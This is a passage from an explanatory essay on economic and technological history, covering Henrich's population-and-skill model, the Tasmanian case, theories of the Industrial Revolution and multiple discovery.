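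In Henrich's model, *N* people all try to copy the most skilled person among them. Most end up worse than that person, and a typical learner falls short by an amount *α* (alpha). But learners make different mistakes and guesses, and a few end up better than the person they copied. *β* (beta) measures how widely the results vary. For a particular bell-like curve with a long tail of unusually good results, the average skill of the group changes in each generation by:

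−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, which rises by about 2.3 each time *N* grows tenfold. The number 0.577 comes from the shape of the curve. The first term is the skill that people lose in copying. The second is what they gain by copying the best person instead of an average one. It grows with *N* because the best of 1,000 people is usually better than the best of ten. It also grows with *β*, so a group gains when its learners make different mistakes.

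Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel out, which happens when:

*N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

If *α*/*β* is 8, the group needs about 1,670 learners (e^7.423, where e is about 2.718) to avoid decline. A slightly easier skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 620, while a harder one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first and could keep improving the easy ones.

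Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the most skilled person. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if everyone copies a parent or if everyone copies the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that young people often learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is clearly better. Adding some parental teaching to Henrich's equation slows the change in skill but doesn't change the number of learners needed.

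That last result depends on children matching their parents' skill on average. If skill is also lost between parent and child, only learners who copy the best person can be relied on to replace that person. The group might then need to be up to twice as large if half its members learned only from their parents. The model still works with that change, as long as at least some people know who is best and can learn from them.

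Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a group would abandon a skill just because its members had become worse at it. Suppose an epidemic kills some skilled net makers, and the survivors' nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. With fewer people to feed, the survivors could keep using the nets, and they could also practise more.

### Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears, nets and sewn bark canoes.

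At least some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear across the island around the same time, and Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were surprised to see them catch fish and disgusted at the idea of eating fish. Stone tools became slightly finer, as the model predicts if they were easier to learn to make.

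About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich counts only one sex for each skill and leaves out children and the old, which gives a pool of about 800 learners, well below the 1,670 needed for a ratio of 8. But he had no measurements of *α* or *β* for any real tool, so the calculation shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

Several archaeologists think the Tasmanians had good reasons to give up some of their tools and skills. Grease and ochre may have kept out the cold and wet better than clothes did, and seals may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich replies by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is farther from the equator than Tasmania and has similar winds and vegetation. People there fished, sewed capes and moccasins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They also outnumbered the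 Tasmanians by at least two to one and had contact with larger groups to the north. Climate is therefore unlikely to explain all the Tasmanian losses, but the comparison cannot establish that population was the cause.

The evidence of loss is also weaker than it looks. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich accepts this possibility but says his argument does not depend on fishing. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built bark canoes, mined ochre and learned long songs and stories, all of which seem harder than making bone points.

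That is a serious problem for the model, which predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on one case. They may be right about the theory, but a simpler explanation for much of the gap between Tasmania and the mainland may be that mainlanders invented or borrowed things after the sea rose, and the Tasmanians never had a chance to copy them. Kremer's loop would explain that without anyone losing a skill.

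### Do larger groups have better tools?

Pacific islands offer a better test than a single case because there are many of them and the sea limits contact between them. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing tools in ten island groups at about the time Europeans first arrived. They counted the tools and the working parts in each. In two examples that the science writer Matt Ridley gives from the study, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. The islands with more people, such as Hawaii with about 275,000, had more tools and more complicated ones.

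Ten island groups is a small sample, and the anthropologist Dwight Read disputes the result. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, he analyzes data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania and concludes that none of the three supports Henrich's model.

In 2013, Maxime Derex, who later ran the wheel experiment, and his colleagues tested the effect of group size in a laboratory by putting 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net and then had 15 rounds to draw one in a computer game. Nets earned more but were harder to make. After each round, the students saw the scores of others in their group and could study the steps behind one of the designs. The larger groups developed more effective designs, according to Science News' *Bigger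 numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*.

*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the larger groups did worse. One experiment can therefore support opposite conclusions, which is awkward for both sides.

Nature reported Derex's experiment together with another published in 2013, in which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues set up chains of ten generations, each made up of five people. In some chains, learners could see the work of everyone in the previous generation, and in others only one person's. One task was to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Performance improved over the generations only in the chains where learners had five people to learn from. The other task was to tie a system of climbing knots, which experts taught to the first generation. Skill declined in both kinds of chain,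 but it declined less where learners had five people to watch. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi also found an advantage for larger groups, using jigsaw puzzles and 80 participants.

So having more people to learn from can help, at least when learners can easily see whose work is best. It is less clear whether this explains the tools of real societies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Only two of them, Kline and Boyd's and one covering 45 small farming and herding societies, found that population mattered. In four of the others, only environmental risk mattered. People who may starve if a hunt fails have good reason to build elaborate harpoons and traps. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) goes further and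 argues that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support the risk explanation.

Henrich and colleagues reply that most of these studies counted the wrong people, because the model applies to everyone who shares ideas. A band of 200 hunters in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. Muthukrishna and Henrich likewise treat a society as a "collective brain" whose connections matter as well as its size.

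This is a fair reply, since a small country like Belgium doesn't rely only on its own inventions. But it makes the theory hard to test, because unless researchers measure contact, they can explain away any small group with good tools by saying it must have been well connected. Both studies that found a population effect also looked at people who produced at least some of their own food. Larger farming societies often have specialists such as carpenters and blacksmiths, who get better because they practise one craft all day. Larger populations would then tend to have better tools even if Henrich's mechanism had no effect. The case for a population effect is reasonable for farmers but weak for hunter-gatherers.

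### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

People were hunter-gatherers for most of the period that Kremer's equation covers. If the loop hardly worked among them, growth may have been steady for very long stretches and jumped a few times, most obviously with farming and industry, rather than accelerating smoothly from the Stone Age to the twentieth century.

The researcher David Roodman has made the most careful recent case for smooth acceleration. In 2020 he fitted a model with feedback and random shocks to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. A single accelerating process described the series fairly well, and in the model's typical path, output reached infinity around the middle of this century. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, objected that the early data cannot distinguish smooth acceleration from separate jumps.

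Garfinkel's objection looks right, because nobody measured output in the ancient world. Hanson (2000) explains how the economist Brad DeLong produced one widely used series. DeLong noticed that between about 1850 and 1950 the population grew faster when income per person was higher. He assumed the same relation held earlier and used population growth to estimate the missing incomes. His output figures are therefore largely derived from the population figures, so fitting a curve to both does not test it on two independent sets of data.

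The population figures are poor too. Growth over the 10,000 years from 10,000 BC averaged about 0.05 per cent a year if the lowest estimate of the starting population is right, and about 0.03 per cent if the highest is. Kremer's own figures give less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. Growth clearly sped up, but three averages are weak evidence of whether it did so gradually.

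When Kremer tested for sudden breaks using all his data, he found no clear break in 1800, when industry was spreading. He did find one when he left out the decades after 1960, when birth rates were falling. He thinks research may have become more productive around 1800, or that a group of related inventions may have made each other easier to discover.

Evidence from individual societies also suggests that the loop was stronger in some places than in others. Lenton and Scheffer (2023), in *Spread of the cycles*, report that comparisons of pre-industrial societies show no sign of it among hunter-gatherers, whose numbers depend heavily on how much wild food the land provides. For farming societies, they cite an estimate of about 0.25 for the loop's gain. In the usual sense of gain, this means each improvement leads to another a quarter as large. Together, these further improvements add about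 a third to the original one, which is helpful but far from explosive growth.

Farming may therefore have started the loop, or at least made it much stronger. In that case Kremer's equation describes the last few thousand years well but the several hundred thousand before them poorly. It also cannot explain why people started farming, or why industry began when and where it did.

### What the loop cannot explain

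The loop explains the pace of progress better than it explains anything else. Kremer's inventors are people who are "lucky or smart enough" to have a new idea. Growth can speed up without anyone deliberately steering it, because with enough inventors, their individual luck averages out. A continent with thousands of villages will probably get a better plough much sooner than a single village, which may wait centuries.

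But technology in these equations is a single number. A better plough and a better irrigation ditch can raise it by the same amount, even if they lead to very different societies. The equations also assume that people can turn new ideas into more food or more researchers.

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) drops that assumption in a simulation. Each society has one string of ones and zeros for its technology and another for its needs and goals. The closer the match, the more resources the society gets, which it uses to change either string. If both strings have 20 digits, an 80 per cent match produces 12 units of resources, while a 50 per cent match produces none, because useless technology uses up everything the useful technology produces. Most simulated societies ran out of resources and stopped changing. Growth without limit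 was rare, and it required technology and goals to develop together, with some random changes in both. Real societies may do better than the simulated ones, but the simulation shows that a feedback loop can stall.

The equations are just as limited in showing who benefits. In Kremer's simple version, income per person stays constant by assumption until birth rates fall, and every improvement goes into feeding more people at the old standard of living. A farmer could have a better plough than any of his ancestors and still be exactly as poor as they were. The result is also the same whether he owned his land or worked it as a slave, as long as the population grew with the food supply.

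## What caused the Industrial Revolution?

Machines, factories and coal power spread first in Britain, mostly between about 1760 and 1850, in what historians call the Industrial Revolution. The idea feedback loop does not explain why they spread there first. Some explanations start from geography and accident, such as where the coal lay, and others from incentives, such as high wages or secure property. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives more weight to people who set out to improve how things were made.

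In 1700, England and Wales got about half their energy from coal and most of the rest from people, draught animals and firewood. By 1850, they used nearly 11 times as much energy, and 92 per cent of it came from coal. In the late 1760s, James Hargreaves perfected the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, and Samuel Crompton's more complicated mule followed in 1779. Between 1760 and 1830, England added 2,600 miles of canals to its 1,400 miles of navigable rivers. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

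### When did growth begin?

The traditional date for the start of economic growth is around 1800. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, put it two centuries earlier, using English wages and population from 1250 to 1860. Like Kremer's model, theirs assumes that land is fixed, so wages fall when more people work it. In its simplest version:

*w* = constant + *a* − *α* × *l*

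Here *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *l* is the logarithm of the number of workers, and *a* is the logarithm of productivity, which is how much a given amount of land and labour produces. *α* (alpha) measures how steeply wages fall as workers become more plentiful. The Black Death of 1348 killed so many people so quickly that the change in wages afterwards gives an estimate of *α*, about 0.7. With that value, halving the number of workers raises wages by about 62 per cent even if productivity stays the same.

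Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. During the seventeenth century, the economy began to support more people at a given wage than before.

In their preferred version, which also allows for capital such as buildings and machines, productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800, and by about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860, which is still only about half a per cent a year.

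The start date is uncertain. The simplest version of the model gives a 60 per cent chance that growth began before the 1640s, when the English Civil War broke out, and a 73 per cent chance that it began before 1680. The fuller versions also put the most likely date at 1600. Clark, who criticised Maddison's income figures, has a rival series in which English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But he admitted that its swings would be inexplicable if they were real, and the series fits badly with an estimate that farm productivity rose by 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850.

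### Secure property

A start around 1600 seems too early for one of the best-known explanations. In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that growth depended on the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which the Crown had to share power with Parliament and the common-law courts. The Crown could no longer easily seize property or refuse to pay its debts. People then had more reason to invest because they expected to keep their gains.

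But in the simplest version of the model, productivity had already risen by 34 per cent between 1600 and 1680. Growth hardly sped up afterwards, from 4.2 per cent a decade between 1640 and 1680 to 4.5 per cent between 1680 and 1810. The Glorious Revolution therefore probably did not start growth, although it may have helped to keep it going, for example through the many acts Parliament later passed to reorganise rights over land.

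Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson proposed a longer chain of causes in 2005, in which Atlantic trade enriched merchants who wanted their property protected from the Crown and won that protection through the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. Their main evidence is that western Europe became more urban than other regions after 1500, especially in countries that traded across the Atlantic. This fits the new dates better, because trade could have started growth before the political changes. But if secure property was the crucial last step, productivity growth should have sped up once merchants had it, and Bouscasse and colleagues find no sharp rise.

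Property rights may also have mattered earlier, and for people lower down the social scale. By the sixteenth century many English yeomen, who farmed on a modest scale, had gained firm rights to their land after a long series of court decisions and the collapse of serfdom, so they could keep what they gained by farming better. The timing fits this explanation as well as it fits the Reformation, the spread of printing and the growth of overseas trade, so timing alone cannot identify the cause.

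### Dear labour and cheap coal

Robert Allen, another economic historian, thinks the famous machines appeared in Britain because they were worth inventing only there. His summary for VoxEU begins with trade. Exports of woollen cloth, and later trade with America and India, helped London grow from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700. The city ran short of wood. By the end of the sixteenth century, firewood and charcoal there cost twice as much as coal per unit of energy, so people built houses with narrow fireplaces and chimneys suited to burning coal. Mines in the north-east expanded to supply them.

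Trade also created jobs, which pushed up wages. By Allen's figures, an eighteenth-century labourer in London could buy about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence, while most workers in Europe and Asia could buy little more than the minimum. A British employer therefore had good reason to pay for a machine that used more coal and less labour. In a country with low wages and expensive fuel, the same machine would lose money.

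France provides Allen's best test, because the French government tried hard to copy British technology. An English exile brought a jenny to France in 1771. By the late 1780s England had more than 20,000 jennies and France had only 900, mostly in large state-supported workshops. The government also sponsored an ironworks in Burgundy that used coke, a fuel made from coal. The ironworks had enough money, suitable raw materials and experienced English engineers, but failed commercially because French coal cost too much.

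Allen can also explain why industry later spread. British engineers reduced a steam engine's coal use from 45 pounds per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century to 2 pounds in the mid-nineteenth. Steam engines were then profitable even where coal was expensive.

The wage figures are disputed. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, re-examined the London building records they came from and found that many of the rates were what institutions paid building contractors, who kept part of the money before paying the workers. In a post for the Economic History Society, *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, Stephenson writes that if pay was 25 per cent lower than previously thought, London labourers earned less than those in most of the advanced economies of north-western Europe. She later argued in *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building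 Sites, 1650–1770* (2018) that the men in these records were semi-skilled, and that truly unskilled men often earned little more than half the usual figure.

In *Real Wages Once More*, Allen (2017) found her evidence unpersuasive and replied that any correction would not significantly change the international comparison. He is probably right about Asia. A London labourer who earned three times subsistence, or even twice, instead of four times would still be much better off than one in Beijing or Delhi. A correction of this size matters far more within north-western Europe, where London's lead was smaller.

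A high wage also does not necessarily raise the cost of getting a job done, because a well-fed worker may do more in a day. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, point out that English workers were taller and stronger than those elsewhere, and that French labourers were no cheaper for the amount they produced. This is a serious problem for Allen's account of the jenny, but it does not affect his point about coal prices.

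### Coal and colonies

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz considers the comparison with China more important. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argued that the Yangzi delta, around modern Shanghai, was about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its cities and could import the produce of American land, much of it grown by enslaved people. Most of China's coal lay far north-west of the delta.

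The mines also differed. Those in north-west China were dry and more likely to catch fire, so their owners needed better ventilation and had less use for a pump like Newcomen's.

Pomeranz estimated that replacing the American cotton Britain used in 1830 with wool would have taken over 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. Coal also reduced the need for land, by replacing firewood. England and Wales obtained 75 times as much energy from coal in 1850 as they had from firewood in 1700, more than Britain's forests could have supplied.

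The productivity estimates also support the importance of land. When Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that land's importance stayed constant, they estimated that productivity grew by 16 per cent a decade in the early nineteenth century. When they instead estimated land's importance from the data, it fell by about half between 1760 and 1860, and their estimate of productivity growth dropped to 5 per cent a decade. Much of the apparent burst of better technology was therefore the economy becoming less dependent on land, mainly because coal-fired steam engines could do work that had needed animals and fodder.

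However, coal and colonies explain how growth could continue better than how it began. English productivity had been rising for about two centuries before American cotton arrived in large amounts. In Allen's figures, London labourers also earned several times as much as Asian labourers, who lived near subsistence, although comparisons with Beijing and Delhi do not settle how rich the Yangzi delta was. Coal and colonies were also not enough without people who could use them. Spain and Portugal had large American empires before Britain did, but neither industrialised early.

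Geography also differs from chance. Britain's coal would be in the same place however often history were rerun from 1700, so it is better described as a fortunate condition. Chance did help determine who controlled North America, because the wars and voyages that decided it could have gone differently.

### Mechanics in 41 counties

Kelly and colleagues tested several of these explanations against each other within England. In the mid-eighteenth century, the counties with the highest wages and the old centres of the woollen industry were in the south. By the 1830s the northern textile counties had overtaken them. Lancashire's population had more than quadrupled since 1761, while Gloucestershire, once the leading producer of woollen cloth, had lost the trade to West Yorkshire.

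The researchers wanted to know what the successful counties had in common before they industrialised. To measure mechanical skill in the 1790s, they used the 1851 census, which listed occupations by age. Men in their sixties in 1851 had mostly begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s, so the number of mechanics and toolmakers of that age born in a county is a rough guide to the training available there then. They then compared skills, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets with the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831.

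These factors explained about 70 per cent of the variation between the 41 counties. A county with 1 per cent more skilled men had a textile share about 2 per cent larger, and a county with wages 1 per cent higher had a share about 6 per cent smaller. Literacy, the number of banks and the number of lawyers, which stood in for secure property, added little.

Textile mills might have attracted mechanics, rather than the other way round. To test this, the researchers used the fees for becoming a watchmaker's apprentice between 1750 and 1780, before most of the mills were built. Fees were lower where many masters competed for apprentices. When the researchers estimated skill from these fees alone, its effect rose from about 2 to 3, although the estimate became less precise. Skills and low wages explained little in trades where technology was changing slowly, such as shoemaking and woodworking,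 as expected if mechanics mattered because of the new machines.

The wage result is the opposite of what a simple version of Allen's theory predicts. But Allen was comparing countries, and wages in a low-wage English county might still have been high by world standards. A study of English counties also cannot measure the effect of things they all shared, such as Parliament, the empire or the national market. Kelly and his colleagues themselves reject the idea that low wages and good mechanics caused the Industrial Revolution.

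Coal also mattered, because skills depended on it. Distance from a coalfield did not help explain textile employment once the researchers accounted for how many skilled men a county had, but a county 10 per cent farther from coal had about 3 to 4 per cent fewer mechanics. This was because cheap heat had supported metalworking for centuries, and metalworkers learned to make precise parts. Early mills mostly ran on water, but they needed rollers, spindles and gears that an ordinary carpenter could not make.

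Other customers helped to train these workers without meaning to. Sailors needed navigational instruments, the navy bought anchors and iron cannon, and a fairly large middle class bought watches and fine cutlery. *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022) traces much of Britain's later success to makers of instruments for navigation and surveying, and to watchmakers. The money people spent on watches in 1740 helped to train the men whose successors built cotton machinery.

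### Useful knowledge

Skilled mechanics had existed in many places before the Industrial Revolution, and earlier bursts of invention had faded. Mokyr wants to explain why this one continued. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences highlighted his argument that growth needs a steady supply of useful knowledge, people with the skill to apply it, and a society that lets new technology disrupt old interests. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of growth in which new products replace old ones.

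Mokyr divides useful knowledge into knowing how to do something and knowing why it works. According to Mokyr, a society that relies on recipes, as Hadza bow makers partly do, will eventually run out of improvements because it cannot tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one. Someone who knows why a technique works can adapt it to a new purpose, and a new technique can raise questions for scientists. Newcomen's engine depended on the discovery by experimenters in the mid-1600s that air has weight and pushes into a vacuum.

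Much of this knowledge passed through the Republic of Letters, as European scholars called their network. From about 1500 to the late 1700s, its members exchanged letters and books across borders and religious divisions. They gained a reputation by being the first to publish a discovery and letting others criticize it, which rewarded them for sharing what they knew. Europe's division into rival states protected them, though nobody had intended it to. A writer in trouble with one ruler could often move to another country or have his book printed there, and rulers competed to attract famous scholars.

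In Britain the network reached beyond scholars to manufacturers and craftsmen, many of whom believed that systematic study could improve everyday work. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, argue that Britain's special advantage was its craftsmen, who could adapt and improve other people's inventions. This helps explain why only Britain industrialised early, even though the Republic of Letters covered much of Europe. French inventors also had excellent ideas, but they had fewer people who could build them.

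The theory has two other weaknesses. A culture of improvement spread gradually, so it is hard to name a start date for growth that would contradict the theory. Some of the most important machines also needed no science. Any competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, and a historian of technology has remarked that nothing in the new textile machinery would have puzzled Archimedes. Useful knowledge is a much more plausible cause of the steam engine than of the jenny.

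### Encyclopedia readers and engineers

If knowledge mattered, places with more people interested in science should have grown faster once industry arrived. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) tested this in France using the subscription list for the best-selling edition of the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work that described crafts and machines as well as philosophy. Of the 193 cities in their data, 85 had at least one subscriber.

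Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers grew by about 67 per cent on average and the others by about 30 per cent. Larger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, but a clear gap remained when the researchers compared cities of similar size in the same area. From 1700 to 1750, before French industry took off, the gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Subscribers per person also predicted growth, but literacy did not.

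A survey of about 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847 suggests how this worked. Firms were more productive where the *Encyclopédie* had sold well, but only in industries with many new inventions. Subscribers were rich, but wealth alone does not seem to explain the link, because places with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers. The link held before and after the French Revolution, even though the country's institutions changed radically.

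Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* created these knowledgeable elites, or that knowledge was the deepest cause of growth. Something else, such as local culture, could have produced both curious readers and good businesses. The pattern still fits Mokyr's theory well, especially because it strengthened when there was new technology to adopt.

Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, linked 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849 to 8,328 inventors and their occupations. Engineers hardly appear in these patents before 1760, but they accounted for about 10 per cent by 1800–10 and 20 per cent by the 1840s. They averaged 2.1 patents each, compared with 1.5 for all inventors, and covered a wider range of technologies.

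Joseph Bramah's career shows the change. He trained as a carpenter, installed water closets, and took out his first patent in 1778 as a cabinet maker. From 1795 he called himself an engineer, and went on to patent a hydraulic press, a beer engine, a planing machine, a machine for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen.

To test whether "engineer" was just a new word for a successful inventor, Hanlon compared the same people before and after they adopted the title. They filed about 0.25 more patents a year afterwards. Part of that increase is automatic, because someone could only enter the data as an engineer by filing a patent. Excluding the first year as an engineer, the gain was about 0.07 a year, which is still noticeable against an average of 0.32.

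French patents show no similar rise in engineers between 1791 and 1843, and many of the engineers working in France were British. The profession emerged after industrialisation had begun, so it cannot have started the process, but it could help explain why invention did not fade again. Earlier inventors had mostly been manufacturers improving their own trade or gentlemen with a hobby, but now a growing number of people invented for a living.

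### What the improvers were trying to do

Some of these people had large ambitions. In the early 1600s the English philosopher Francis Bacon argued that the organised study of nature should improve human life, and the founders of the Royal Society took up his programme in 1660. In 1754 the drawing master William Shipley founded the Society of Arts, which paid prizes for useful inventions. In 1761 it offered a prize for a machine that could spin six threads at once, a few years before Hargreaves built his jenny. More than half of 759 skilled craftsmen and engineers whom Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied belonged to a scientific society or published what they had discovered.

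Bacon and his followers wanted knowledge to raise living standards in general, over many generations. That is closer to deliberate steering than anything Newcomen attempted, and they partly succeeded. But they aimed for more knowledge and better ways of making things, and had no plan for the kind of society that would result.

Most improvers had narrower aims. Matthew Boulton, for example, wanted a big market for engines. When Watt offered him the right to make the engine in three counties, Boulton replied in 1769 that it was not worth his while to make engines for so few, but well worth it to make them for the whole world.

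Even the best-informed people of the time did not expect growth to continue indefinitely. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a country would eventually acquire all the riches that its soil, climate and position allowed, and would then stop growing, with low wages and profits. Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, but by then coal was already freeing Britain from the limits of its land. The French philosopher Condorcet did predict progress without limit, in a book published in 1795, but coal and steam played little part in his forecast.

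The improvers also could not know which workers would gain from the new machines, or how long it would take. They knew that coal smoke was filthy, but the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius did not calculate how much the planet would warm with more carbon dioxide in the air until 1896.

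## Would the same inventions and the same industrial takeoff have come anyway?

If James Hargreaves had died as a child, someone else might have built a spinning jenny a few years later, or people might have gone on spinning one thread at a time for another century. The best evidence comes from cases where two people independently made the same invention, or where two continents developed without contact.

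This evidence suggests that many important inventions did not depend on any one person. It is much weaker evidence that the industrial takeoff, the start of sustained and rapid growth, would have come anyway, because only one country has ever industrialised without another to copy.

### Inventions that several people made

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. Researchers call this multiple discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876.

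*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, by the sociologist Merton (1963), says that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which people independently made the same discovery. Merton had already argued that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. The historian Brooke summarised his view as being that these were "merely forestalled multiples", because someone else would have made the discovery if the first discoverer had not. Researchers do give up when others get ahead of them. *Convergence*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), reports that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard described dropping a set of questions after he saw several other people start on them.

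Secrecy during the Second World War stopped nuclear physicists from learning that another team had already made the same discovery. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, independently worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction, though their notation and assumptions differed. Four of the teams treated it only as theory, while one of the two that used it in experiments went on to build the bomb. So someone would probably have found the formula in any case, but the teams put it to very different uses.

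Merton thought geniuses mattered because each did the work of many lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. Lord Kelvin made 30 discoveries that other scientists are known to have made independently, so replacing him would have taken many scientists.

### What counts as the same invention?

Ogburn and Thomas's list defines multiple inventions loosely. It credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, although Stevin lived about 1,800 years later and knew Archimedes' work. Almost any invention counts as a multiple if the definition is vague enough. The patent scholar Mark Lemley argued that separate teams had invented nearly all important technologies at about the same time. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011) replies that patent law uses a stricter definition, under which near-simultaneous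 inventions are rare. For example, Glenn Curtiss became famous for his aeroplanes soon after the Wright brothers, but he first approached the field in 1906, when he tried to sell engines to the Wrights, who had already flown.

Inventors who never met may also have learned from the same source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection after reading Malthus on population. Wallace could clearly have replaced Darwin, but their agreement does not show that anyone would have had the idea at that time without Malthus. Multiple discovery is good evidence that a particular person was replaceable, but much weaker evidence that rerunning history from a century earlier would produce the same idea.

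Lists of multiples also cannot show how common they are, because the compilers did not check every discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2 per cent said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every new protein structure in a shared database, more than one team had been working on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. Disputes at the US patent office suggest a rate of only about 0.02 per cent for patents.

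At rates this low, most ideas seem to depend on the people who first publish them. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody else will do so within 20 years.

But most papers and patents are not very important. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked for independent work on about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, someone else had at least described a plausible version or seriously tried to build one. For 72, or 38 per cent, at least two people succeeded or came close.

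The larger figure is generous. It includes the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, although he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Independence is also hard to establish. Potter left out Thomas Hancock, an apparent rival to Charles Goodyear, because Hancock seems to have started work on tougher rubber only after he got a sample of Goodyear's.

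The gap between 38 per cent and 2 or 3 per cent is too large for these problems to explain. A more likely reason is that important research questions attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance of someone else making a discovery is 10 per cent instead of 2 or 3, the chance of a 20-year wait falls to 12 per cent. Clancy therefore thinks the major advances in science and technology would probably have come anyway, while the minor ones could easily have been different. He worries most about ideas that nobody recognises as important until later, since few people are working on them.

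### How much could chance explain?

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance could explain why several people independently make the same discovery. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples would end up with one hand on them, some with several and some with none.

If each possible discovery has an average of *m* independent successes, and the successes fall at random, the share with exactly *k* discoverers is:

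e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

Here *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. This is the Poisson distribution. With 1,000 apples and 1,000 people, *m* is 1. Price compared the result with 261 multiples that Merton had collected.

| Independent discoverers | Price's prediction | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
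| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

The match is good except at the bottom, probably because a few problems attract much larger crowds than the rest.

In Price's model, people make 632 of the 1,000 possible discoveries. About 42 per cent of these (264) are multiples, which is close to Potter's 38 per cent for major inventions. The other 368 have a single discoverer, although nobody in the model is cleverer than anyone else, so being the only person to make a discovery is not proof of genius. But people miss the remaining 368 possible discoveries, or 37 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discoveries are inevitable.

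The psychologist Dean Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the Poisson distribution also fits Ogburn and Thomas's list. He later analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found the most support for chance, then the spirit of the times, then genius.

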